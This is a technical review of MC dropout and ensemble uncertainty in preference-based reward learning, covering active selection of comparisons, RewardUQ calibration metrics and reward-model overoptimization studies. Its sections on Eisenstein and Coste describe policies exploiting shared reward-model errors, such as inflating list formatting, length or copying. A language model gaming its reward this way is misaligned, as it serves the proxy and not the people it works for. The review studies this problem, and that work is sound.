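The earlier comparison of 15, 30 and 60 masks, which used a hopping robot, has the same problem. A constant reward averaged 1,193 on that task, higher than any of the dropout scores, so the task was a poor test of how many masks dropout needs.

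With only three runs per result, one bad run can also change the conclusion. Shin and colleagues therefore report a second average, the interquartile mean, which here gives the middle run four times the weight of the highest or lowest. In the larger maze, this average is 90.6 for random pairs, 91.4 for ensemble disagreement and 77.7 for dropout disagreement. The ensemble's lead over random pairs shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8. Dropout disagreement is still behind random pairs, but by 13 points instead of 19.

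On Kitchen-Complete, dropout disagreement has an ordinary mean of 48.5 but an interquartile mean of 82.6, which is above the 75.2 for random pairs. The score counts completed subtasks, so it can't be negative, and the interquartile mean of three such scores can be at most 25% above their ordinary mean. Here it is 70% above, so the two averages must come from different runs or use different scales. I would put little weight on either.

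### Better predictions, worse policies

Dropout's choices looked much better on held-out comparisons. This table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each reward model ordered correctly after ten rounds.

| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, votes | Dropout, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 86.7 | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| Larger maze | 68.6 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| Running robot | 87.3 | 94.2 | 92.7 |
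| Hopping robot | 92.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Traffic | 84.1 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Robot arm | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

With the same number of labels, reward models were more accurate on all six tasks when comparisons were chosen by dropout disagreement than when they were chosen at random, and about as accurate as with the ensemble. Dropout with information gain beat random pairs on five tasks. But greater accuracy did not always produce a better policy. In the larger maze, the dropout model ordered 79.5% of pairs correctly and its policy scored 52.6, while the model trained on random pairs ordered 68.6% correctly and its policy scored 71.6.

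One possible reason is that a comparison only tests the total reward of a movement, whereas the policy learns from the reward at each step. Suppose movement A has true rewards of 1, 1 and 1, and movement B has 0, 0 and 0. A reward model that gives A's steps 3, −1 and −1 and B's steps 0, 0 and 0 orders the pair correctly, because A's predicted total is 1 and B's is 0. But a policy trained on these rewards would learn to avoid two of A's three good steps.

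Another possible reason is that the ensemble produces better rewards whatever pairs it chooses. If seven networks make independent errors of the same size, averaging their rewards shrinks the typical error to 38% of that size. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks to 76%. Shin and colleagues don't explain how they combined the seven networks' rewards for policy training, or what kind of network they used for random pairs. We therefore can't tell from the policy scores how much is due to the chosen pairs and how much to the model trained on them.

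A cleaner experiment would train the same kind of reward model on each set of chosen pairs, as Beluch and colleagues did with images.

Policy training itself also adds a lot of variation. Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of each action and deliberately lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings. The results changed considerably:

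| Task and policy learner | Random pairs | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, AWR | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Small maze, CQL | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 | 102.3 | 95.2 |
| Larger maze, AWR | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Larger maze, CQL | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 | 1.6 | 34.5 |

In the small maze, dropout disagreement went from performing slightly worse than ensemble disagreement to performing much better. Shin and colleagues conclude that, with CQL, dropout does better than an ensemble, although the larger maze is a clear exception.

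This procedure chooses all the pairs before policy training begins, so the policy learner can't affect their quality. A ranking that reverses when the policy learner changes is therefore weak evidence about the pairs. The accuracy results don't have this problem and favour dropout over random selection, but they could still reflect differences between the networks.

### Questions answered by people

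Shin and colleagues ran their six-person study in the larger maze. Each method chose 15 of each person's 100 answers for training. In a pooled version, the methods chose from all 600 answers. The scores are raw. Using the true reward gives 134.6, and taking random actions gives 44.8.

| Answers | Random pairs | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information gain |
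|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six people pooled | 122.5 | 122.6 | 103.6 | 106.2 | 106.9 |
| Average of separate models | 119.8 | 117.3 | 116.8 | 105.8 | 109.6 |

Using the ensemble to choose questions did not improve its results. Shin and colleagues suggest that 100 questions per person were too few to choose from, and that selection matters more with a larger pool.

Both dropout methods scored below random pairs for all six people, which makes bad luck in policy training a less convincing explanation. But a small pool should also limit the harm from poor choices, and the two dropout methods still lost 10 to 14 points on average. This suggests that the dropout network may have produced worse rewards for policy training, whichever questions it chose.

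### Comparing each model with itself

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids much of this confusion by training each kind of reward model once on chosen comparisons and once on random ones. The difference between each model's two scores therefore comes from the choice of comparisons.

Their paper introduces a new method, PreferenceEKF, which keeps a probability distribution over a small set of directions in which the network's weights can move. It works as follows:

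1. Train the network on 8 labelled comparisons and save its weights at many points during training.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most.
3. Start with a normal distribution over positions along these directions.
4. After each new answer, update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements.
5. Draw 100 sets of weights from the distribution and choose the next comparison by information gain.

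The update makes PreferenceEKF quite different from dropout. For a single direction with variance *v*, the new variance after an answer is

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v\,s}{h^2 v + s}$$

Here *s* is the assumed noise in the answer, and *h* measures how much the predicted preference changes when the weights move in that direction. Zhou and Biyik set both the starting variance and the noise to 0.07. If *h* is 1, the first answer halves the variance to 0.035, and the second reduces it to 0.023. The full method also adds a very small amount of variance at each step. Each answer is guaranteed to reduce uncertainty about similar comparisons, which is also true of the Bayesian linear head but not of dropout.

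The experiments used 12 control tasks with 12 runs each. After the 8 initial comparisons, each method could choose up to 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The simulated answers followed Bradley-Terry probabilities, so about 5 to 15% of them favoured the worse movement. The dropout network used a rate of 0.3 and 100 masks, and the ensemble had five networks. The other two baselines were the Laplace approximation, applied to the whole network, and last-layer sampling, which draws the final layer's weights from their posterior with a Markov chain.

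Zhou and Biyik measured the log-likelihood of held-out answers, which is the negative of the training loss, and averaged it over the learning curve. A method therefore scores higher if it learns quickly, as well as if it ends with good predictions. They report differences between methods, and the scores in the table are calculated from these, relative to PreferenceEKF with chosen comparisons.

| Method | Chosen comparisons | Random comparisons | Gain from choosing | p-value |
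|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Last-layer sampling | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Dropout was the only method that did worse, on average, with chosen comparisons than with random ones. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The reported confidence interval extends down only to −0.05, and if it is roughly symmetric, a true gain above about 0.02 is unlikely, compared with the ensemble's gain of 0.12.

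Zhou and Biyik write in part of their discussion that every method did better with comparisons chosen by information gain. Their significance tests contradict this for dropout, as they acknowledge when they present the tests.

In the table, the ensemble led dropout by 0.06 with random comparisons and by 0.20 with chosen ones, so about 70% of its final lead came from choosing better comparisons. In Beluch and colleagues' result on small photos, by contrast, most of the ensemble's lead at 85% accuracy seemed to come from better predictions.

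However, the model mattered more than the choice of comparisons. PreferenceEKF did better with random comparisons than the ensemble did with chosen ones, and choosing comparisons barely improved PreferenceEKF. A good uncertainty estimate may therefore improve predictions without saving many labels.

Last-layer sampling, which treats all the earlier layers as fixed just as last-layer dropout does, did almost as well as PreferenceEKF. At least in these small networks, a method can therefore choose useful comparisons without representing uncertainty about the earlier layers.

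### Was the dropout baseline too weak?

Dropout's poor result may partly reflect a badly trained network. In a separate test with three runs, Zhou and Biyik varied the number of masks or networks and measured the log-likelihood at the end of training. With 100 samples, it was −0.26 for PreferenceEKF, −0.31 for the ensemble and −0.72 for dropout. If these are natural logarithms, a model that always predicts an even chance would score −0.69, slightly better than dropout.

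The dropout network may still have ordered more than half of the pairs correctly, since a few confident mistakes can lower this score a lot. But probabilities that are no better than a coin flip are a poor basis for choosing which pairs humans should label. Using more masks didn't reliably improve the score, which varied between −0.61 and −0.82 with no clear trend from 5 masks to 150.

Zhou and Biyik tried many noise settings for PreferenceEKF but only one dropout rate, 0.3. That rate may have been too high for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on at most 68 labels. Their results are strong evidence against this dropout network but weaker evidence against a carefully tuned one.

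The weak baseline could also help explain why Shin and colleagues found that choosing questions with dropout improved accuracy. They used dropout only in the last layer, so it interfered less with the rest of the network, and their labels had no errors. They also measured accuracy, which doesn't reflect overconfidence, whereas log-likelihood penalizes it heavily. Still, Zhou and Biyik used four times as many runs per task and kept the model type fixed, so their result is better evidence about selection itself.

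Label errors may also explain why different acquisition functions did best in the two papers. Shin and colleagues got their best results on three of the five main tasks with ensemble vote disagreement. Zhou and Biyik found information gain best overall, followed by vote disagreement and then entropy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, wrong answers are most common when two movements are nearly equal. Vote disagreement, unlike information gain, can rank such pairs highly. This weakness matters much less with error-free labels, because even a close comparison gets the correct answer.

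The results also weakened the case for using dropout to save computation. PreferenceEKF ran about five times faster than the ensemble and was also faster than dropout, because it updated only on the newest answer while the other methods retrained on all the answers so far. When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to the computing budget that PreferenceEKF used for updates, the dropout network, the ensemble and the Laplace method all failed to learn the preferences.

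### Policies, images and human labels

The methods Zhou and Biyik compared differed greatly in log-likelihood, but policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly, and about as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Some of the tasks use recordings of expert behaviour, which a policy can imitate to do well. So, as in the earlier experiments, policy scores from fixed recordings do not distinguish well between selection rules.

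The experiments in three tasks with camera images used a pretrained image network with a small reward head, which is closer to how people build language reward models. The whole network was fine-tuned on 150 labelled comparisons before more were chosen. PreferenceEKF and the ensemble performed about equally well, and dropout did worse. The advantage of choosing comparisons over picking them at random varied between tasks.

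Zhou and Biyik also replaced the simulated answers with crowd-sourced human labels. None of the five methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. They think this is because the labels came from many people with different preferences, while their models assume a single set of preferences. If so, even the ensemble's large gain in simulation depends on one consistent judge, which most datasets of human preferences don't have.

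## Language reward models: does the spread predict error?

Most of the control experiments trained small networks from random weights. A language reward model starts from a large pretrained model, which every dropout mask or ensemble member shares. Pretraining greatly reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs, but it may cause all the versions to make the same mistakes. Their disagreement would then be a poor guide to error.

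### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, a project at ETH Zurich, compares dropout with three other methods under a single evaluation procedure.

| Method | Trained part | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Whole language model, with DPO | 20 masks before the output layer |
| Head ensemble | 20 small heads on a frozen model | Differences between heads |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head | Differences between adapters |
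| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on a frozen model | Approximate posterior over the head's weights |

The head ensemble is a popular design, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses to choose comparisons.

The researchers started from Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They also started from Skywork models, which are Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons labeled by an AI system, and also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

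The final test was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. It covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and each category counts equally. Since the training data came from elsewhere, RewardBench partly tests the reward models on unfamiliar prompts.

### Confident right and confident wrong

The intervals described earlier extend β × *u* on either side of an answer's mean reward, where *u* is its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. In other words, the model is confident when

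$$|r_A-r_B| > \beta\,(u_A+u_B)$$

Suppose β is 2, answer A has a reward of 3 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and answer B has a reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 for A and from 0 to 2 for B. They don't overlap, so the model's ranking of A above B counts as confident. If B's uncertainty were 0.7, its interval would reach 2.4 and overlap A's, and the ranking would no longer count as confident.

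The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right. The confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. A good method has a high confident-true rate and a low confident-false rate, and the ranking score combines the two:

$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

Here *T* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and *CT* and *CF* are how many of each are confident. With α = 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so overall accuracy doesn't matter. With α = 1, the score is the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate, which rewards accuracy much more. The researchers chose α = 0.2.

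Suppose a model predicts 100 pairs. On 50 of them its rewards differ by 2, and it is right on 44. On the other 50 they differ by 0.4, and it is right on 30. These accuracies match its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it is well calibrated. The table shows how the ranking score changes with the uncertainty estimate when β = 2 and the rewards stay the same.

| Uncertainty estimate | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
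|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every answer | 74 | 26 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 for every answer | 44 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 0.25, but higher on 8 of the 50 clear pairs, including 4 of the 6 errors | 40 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 10 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving every answer the same uncertainty, 0.25, doesn't show which answers the model misjudges. It still raises the ranking score from 0.30 to 0.41, because the model is confident only when the rewards are far apart, and those predictions are usually right. Identifying most of the errors among the clear pairs adds only 0.05 more. A high ranking score is therefore weak evidence that the spread predicts error.

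The expected bound calibration error groups comparisons by their lower bound and averages how far the lower bounds exceed the observed frequencies. The upper bounds give the same result because each pair counts in both directions.

In the example, an uncertainty of 0.25 gives the clear pairs a lower bound of 0.73 and an upper bound of 0.95. Suppose people chose the model's favourite in only 70% of these pairs, instead of the predicted 88%. The lower bound would then be 0.03 too high on a quarter of the comparisons, making the bound calibration error about 0.008. This is below the limit of 0.01 that the researchers used when choosing settings, even though the predictions for these pairs are off by 18 percentage points. With an uncertainty of 1, the lower bound would fall to 0.12 and the bound calibration error would be zero.

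### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method.

Starting from a Skywork model improved both accuracy and the confident-true rate. The difference was largest for methods that keep the language model frozen, because they depend entirely on the features it already computes. With general Qwen 3 models as the starting point, the frozen methods did worse than dropout and the adapter ensemble, which can adapt those features. Dropout did relatively well here, but the reason may be that the whole model was fine-tuned. To find out, one could test the same DPO model with dropout off, or give every answer the average dropout spread and recalculate the score.

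All four methods had similar calibration. In the two Qwen 3 sizes that the researchers examined closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 and the bound calibration error below 0.01. The methods were similar partly because the researchers first rejected settings with poor calibration on held-out UltraFeedback data, then chose among the rest by highest ranking score.

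Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. The confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Smaller models kept more of their predictions near 0.5, but were still slightly overconfident in the rest. Bound calibration error also rose sharply at 32 billion parameters for the head ensemble on a general Qwen 3 model. The dropout tests stopped at 4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether dropout has the same problem in the largest models.

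The choice of β makes the ranking of methods harder to interpret. β was 2 for dropout and the head ensemble but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. With a smaller β, more predictions count as confident, which can raise or lower the score even if the uncertainty estimates stay the same. Some adjustment is reasonable because the methods produce uncertainties on different scales, but a fairer test would tune β for each method.

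Dropout's rewards also came from a model trained with DPO, whereas the other methods trained explicit reward scores, so *RewardUQ* doesn't show how dropout would do in an ordinary reward model. It also didn't use any of the estimates to choose labels, since it was deliberately designed to study them separately from later training.

### Ensembles from one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving worked with much smaller language models in 2022, but they measured the link between spread and error directly. They trained models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters on data from about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then tested the models on other Reddit posts and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries.

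The active learning experiments tested three rules for choosing pairs with the 417-million-parameter model. Uncertainty sampling ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy. The variance rule uses the variance of the preference probability. Thompson sampling picks a random ensemble member and chooses the pair to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of these rules significantly beat random selection on any test set after either 1,024 or 4,096 labels. Each result used five training runs.

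Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because human disagreement varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to mask the model's own ignorance. The variance rule is supposed to avoid this problem, so its failure needed another explanation. The uncertainty estimates could be poor, the rule could be a bad way to use good estimates, or all the pairs could be about equally informative.

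For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability from the simulated judge described earlier, then correlated it with the ensemble's variance. The correlation rose from about 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. Larger models did slightly better. Training each member on a different random part of the data made no significant difference.

They conclude that active learning failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. That seems only partly right, because a correlation of 0.36 should still be of some use. If the estimates and errors follow normal distributions, the pair with the highest ensemble variance out of 16 would have an error that is, on average, 0.64 standard deviations above that of a randomly chosen pair, compared with 1.77 for a perfect estimate. Accuracy still didn't improve, which suggests that labels on these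 pairs weren't much more useful, or that the improvement was too small to detect.

The simulated judge was a language reward model, and models trained on the full dataset agreed with only about 61 to 65% of human labels on the Reddit test. Mistakes shared by the judge and the ensemble didn't count as errors, so the spread could correlate less with the model's error in predicting real people's preferences.

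Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They said that staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed but also the diversity that uncertainty estimates depend on. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, or building uncertainty into the pretrained model, for example with dropout.

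### Does shared pretraining hide errors?

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the conjecture about shared pretraining. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

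All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At 3 billion parameters, for example, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of many answers. This selection favours answers that the model overrates, and other reward models can reveal the error only if they don't overrate the same answers.

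On Reddit summaries at the largest size, the average reward of a random summary was 0.67. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other reward models with the same pretraining scored those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Measured against the differently pretrained models, the selecting model overrated its picks by 0.53. Comparing it with models that shared its pretraining detected only 0.25 of this, or 47%.

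The table gives this percentage for each size. For the assistant replies, the reward models picked the best of 32.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 27% | 36% |
| 770 million | 29% | 48% |
| 3 billion | 47% | 59% |

These percentages support Gleave and Irving's conjecture fairly strongly. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning misses a large part of the overestimation that separate pretraining would reveal. However, the percentages come from differences between average rewards, and even the differently pretrained models aren't a perfect standard, because they trained on the same human preferences. The percentage rises with model size in both tasks, so the problem may be smaller in larger models, but three sizes of an old model are too few to establish a trend.

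Dropout masks of one reward model share both its pretraining and its fine-tuning, so their spread would probably miss at least as many errors as that of an ensemble whose members share only pretraining. Apparently no published experiment has tested this, or Gleave and Irving's suggestion of putting dropout into the pretrained model. *RewardUQ* added its dropout layer only for fine-tuning.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained models and trained their summary and assistant reward models with 5% dropout. One could leave that dropout on at prediction time and check whether the spread is larger for answers that differently pretrained models score much lower. Testing dropout during pretraining would take more compute.

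### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to score highly under ensembles of five such reward models, then looked for unusual patterns in their outputs. In the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, news summaries became short and omitted numbers.

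These habits also appeared when the researchers trained against the individual ensemble members, which suggests that the members made the same mistake. High disagreement between members therefore can't identify these answers. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well where a decision is close but underestimate it far from the training data. They say MC dropout may do the same, but they didn't test it.

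The earlier pair with a clear favourite shows one way this could happen. Three features contributed 2, −1 and 0.5 to the favourite's lead, and it won under 91% of the masks. A language model that has learned which features earn high rewards might exaggerate all three differences tenfold, making the contributions 20, −10 and 5. The lead and the spread in the reward difference would both be ten times larger, so the favourite would still win under exactly the same masks. The share of masks favouring the winner would therefore be the same for this extreme answer as for the ordinary one.

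We can test directly whether the disagreement is useful by subtracting it from the reward. If answers with high disagreement tend to be overrated, penalising them should lead to better choices. The table shows how often the highest-scoring of 64 Reddit summaries beat an ordinary summary, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward used to choose | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
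| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |

Averaging the models' scores clearly helped, and separate pretraining helped more. Subtracting the standard deviation made almost no difference, except for a one-point gain with the smallest separately pretrained models, so the disagreement seems to have added little to the average. The larger judge was trained on the same human data, so it may have missed some of the same errors.

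### A more positive result with simulated labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that disagreement between ensemble members was more useful. Their five members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initialization of the reward head and the order of the data. A larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human, so they could measure the true reward of every answer. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

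They compared three ways to combine the members' rewards: the mean, the lowest reward, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With correct labels, using any of the three to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers gave a final true reward up to about 30% higher than using a single model. The mean ignores disagreement, so this improvement isn't evidence that the spread is useful. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the true reward eventually fell as the number of answers grew if the mean was used to choose, but not with the other two rules.

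Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance while training a language model on the rewards. When the language model trained on the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew by a factor of about 2.5. With the variance penalty, it grew by only 20%. So disagreement increased as the language model moved towards answers that exploited individual reward models, and the penalty kept it away from many of those answers.

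The two papers used different data, which probably explains much of the contrast. Random label errors affect each reward model in an ensemble somewhat differently, so the models' mistakes should partly differ, but a consistent human bias towards longer summaries shifts all their scores in the same direction. Coste and colleagues' simulated labels contained random errors but not human biases, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results are more relevant to real preferences.

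Dropout would probably miss these consistent biases too, because a model that gives long answers higher scores will usually still do so when some of its units are removed.

### Recent measurements on unfamiliar answers

Few studies have directly compared dropout spread with error on unfamiliar prompts. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine a closely related question, whether dropout can identify meaningless differences in reward. Many questions have several equally good answers, but reward models normally give each answer a different score.

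In their example, the prompt is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave very different scores to two correct answers, −1.3 for Novak Djokovic and −19.3 for Robert Farah. It also scored Jack Sock, who didn't win a title there that year, above Farah, at −18.8.

Viswanathan and colleagues run an existing reward model with MC dropout, use the variance to decide which rewards are close enough to count as equal, and group the answers accordingly. They then measure discriminative ability, which is how often a better answer gets a higher reward, and specificity, which is how often two equally good answers get the same reward within a small tolerance.

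Grouping consistently improved the specificity of a set of popular reward models on the RewardBench 2 questions that have several correct answers. It modestly reduced their discriminative ability, but the average of the two measures rose. In tests of mathematics and instruction following, language models trained on the grouped rewards often did much better than those trained on the original rewards, and never did significantly worse.

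These results suggest that the dropout spread has a useful size, but not necessarily that it is larger where the model is more wrong. A fixed tolerance, the same for every answer and without dropout, would also remove small differences. In the paper's simplified model, the average of the two measures is 0.5 for raw rewards, 0.83 with the best fixed tolerance, and 1 with ideal grouping. A fixed tolerance therefore achieves two thirds of the possible improvement there without an uncertainty estimate for each answer.

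The Wimbledon example also shows that a wider spread can fix little. Any tolerance large enough to treat −1.3 and −19.3 as equal would also include the wrong answer at −18.8. Scoring these answers correctly requires information about which players won, which the spread doesn't provide.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards, and they adjust the width of this range using separate examples with known rewards. They argue that ensembles and repeated dropout passes take too much compute while a language model is training. That objection is much weaker for last-layer dropout, as the earlier compute estimate showed.

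Their method guarantees that, on average, the range contains the true reward at least as often as intended. But if a quarter of the answers were unfamiliar, a 90% range could contain the true reward for every familiar answer and for only 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Pan and colleagues therefore also prove a result about individual answers, but it requires a large set of adjustment examples and a model that has learned the distribution of rewards accurately. Both guarantees assume that new answers are statistically similar to the adjustment examples. That assumption fails when training pushes a language model towards new kinds of answers, which is also when an estimate of the reward model's error would be most useful.

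## Language models: does choosing comparisons by uncertainty save labels?

An uncertainty estimate that is only loosely related to error could still save labels. Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from letting ensembles choose the comparisons. The main positive result for dropout comes from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, by Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023). *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes their work as among the first to formalise active learning for training language models on human feedback.

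In most experiments of this kind, another model supplies the labels instead of a person. These labels are cheap and fairly consistent, so a saving measured with them may not hold when people do the labeling.

### A rule for choosing prompts

Mehta and colleagues want a language model that answers every prompt well, rather than a reward model that is accurate on every pair of answers. They therefore choose the prompt first, then the two answers.

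For each possible answer *a* to a prompt *x*, they estimate its Borda value, which is the probability that a judge would prefer it to a randomly drawn answer. The estimate has an upper bound *U* and a lower bound *L*. The score of a prompt is

$$\alpha(x)=\max_a U(x,a)-\max_a L(x,a)$$

This is the gap between the best optimistic value and the best pessimistic value. Here are two prompts with two answers each:

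| Prompt | First answer | Second answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Q | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |

The rule chooses Q because it is still unclear which answer to Q is best. A rule based only on spread would choose P, whose second answer has the widest range in the table. But that answer is worse than the first even at its upper bound, so learning more about it wouldn't change which answer the model should give.

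The method then asks the judge to compare the answer with the highest upper bound to a random one. At the end, for each prompt, it recommends the answer that reached the highest lower bound.

Mehta and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version that uses kernel ridge regression. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and this kind of regression predicts the value of a new input from similar ones. The theorem assumes that the reward and the Borda value are both smooth as measured by the kernel, with a known limit *B* on how rough they can be. It also assumes that a gap in reward is at most *M* times the corresponding gap in Borda value. After *T* comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended answer falls short of the best one by at most

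$$O\!\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\left(B+\Phi_T\sqrt{\log\tfrac1\delta}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Phi_T$ is the most information that *T* observations could give about the reward. The bound holds for the worst prompt, so it is stricter than a bound on the average over prompts.

For a linear kernel in *d* dimensions, $\Phi_T$ grows like *d* log *T*, so quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the bound. For the more flexible squared-exponential kernel, $\Phi_T$ can grow like (log *T*) to the power *d* + 1. With ten dimensions, a bound of that form doesn't start to fall until about 3.6 billion comparisons. The theorem also doesn't show that the rule beats random selection, because it bounds only the rule's own error.

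That comparison came from a simulation with ten random reward functions and one-dimensional prompts and answers. Each run started with 25 random comparisons and went up to 500. The rule ended with a smaller shortfall than random selection for both the median prompt and the worst one. It also beat a version that chose answers optimistically but prompts at random. The uncertainty estimates came from a Gaussian process, not dropout.

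### Replacing the kernel with dropout

Moving to language models required three changes. First, the opposing answers come from the language model as it was before preference training, because a random string of tokens would lose to almost any real answer. Second, training works in batches, so the method draws 96 prompts and keeps the 32 with the highest scores. Third, MC dropout replaces the kernel's uncertainty estimate. Mehta and colleagues add a dropout layer with a rate of 0.05 near the end of the network, train the model by DPO, and record how much each token's log-probability varies across dropout masks.

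The theorem doesn't apply to this version. Its proof requires that the true value lie between the bounds with high probability, and that the variances at the chosen points have a limited sum, so that the bounds tighten as labels accumulate. Kernel regression meets both conditions under the theorem's assumptions, but dropout isn't guaranteed to meet either. As the example of citing sources showed, dropout's spread can stay the same however many labels there are.

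Another concern is how the bounds treat long answers. In the version for existing datasets, Mehta and colleagues add four standard deviations to every token's average log-probability for the upper bound and subtract four for the lower. This assumes that all the tokens are wrong in the same direction, the extreme case in the earlier example of answer length. The 100-token answer in that example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, would get bounds 40 above and below its mean log-probability.

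If the version for new answers builds its bounds the same way, the DPO weight of 0.1 reduces this range to 4 on either side. An answer otherwise evenly matched with an average rival would then have a win probability anywhere from 0.02 to 0.98. At 400 tokens, the range would run from almost 0 to almost 1. Most prompts with long answers would score close to 1, and their ranking would mean very little. Haikus are short enough to avoid most of this problem.

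(The paper's printed formula for the standard deviation also omits subtracting the mean. This is presumably a misprint, because the formula would otherwise give a large value for any improbable token, even if dropout didn't affect it.)

### What the dropout experiments found

Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with three language models and four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Models |
|---|---|---|
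| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | Requests that call for a helpful or a harmless reply | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit posts with comments, in 18 categories | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
| Haikus | 28,000 instructions for writing a haiku | GPT-2, Llama-3-8B |
| Jeopardy! | 217,000 quiz questions | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B |

GPT-4o-mini labelled the comparisons during training. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training, with each pair in both orders, to measure how often the trained model won. The only baseline in these experiments chose both prompts and answers at random.

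The rule consistently did better than this baseline, especially later in training. Mehta and colleagues claim an improvement of over 13% in their introduction, but no table supports the figure, and they don't say which experiment it comes from or whether it means percentage points. If random selection won 50% of the time, a 13% improvement could mean a win rate of 56.5% or 63%. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they lacked the resources for many runs. They also report win rates after a given amount of training, not how many labels the rule saved.

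For the quiz questions, the simulated judge ranked correct answers highest, then blank ones, then wrong ones. Neither method significantly improved the win rate, which is unsurprising because learning one fact rarely helps with another. The model trained on chosen comparisons more often left a question blank when it would have been wrong, but both models did this rarely.

These experiments changed how answers were paired as well as which prompts were chosen. The rule compares the answer that has the highest upper bound with a random one, whereas the baseline compares two random answers. The rule's pairs may therefore differ more in quality, and that difference, rather than the uncertainty estimate, could explain the advantage.

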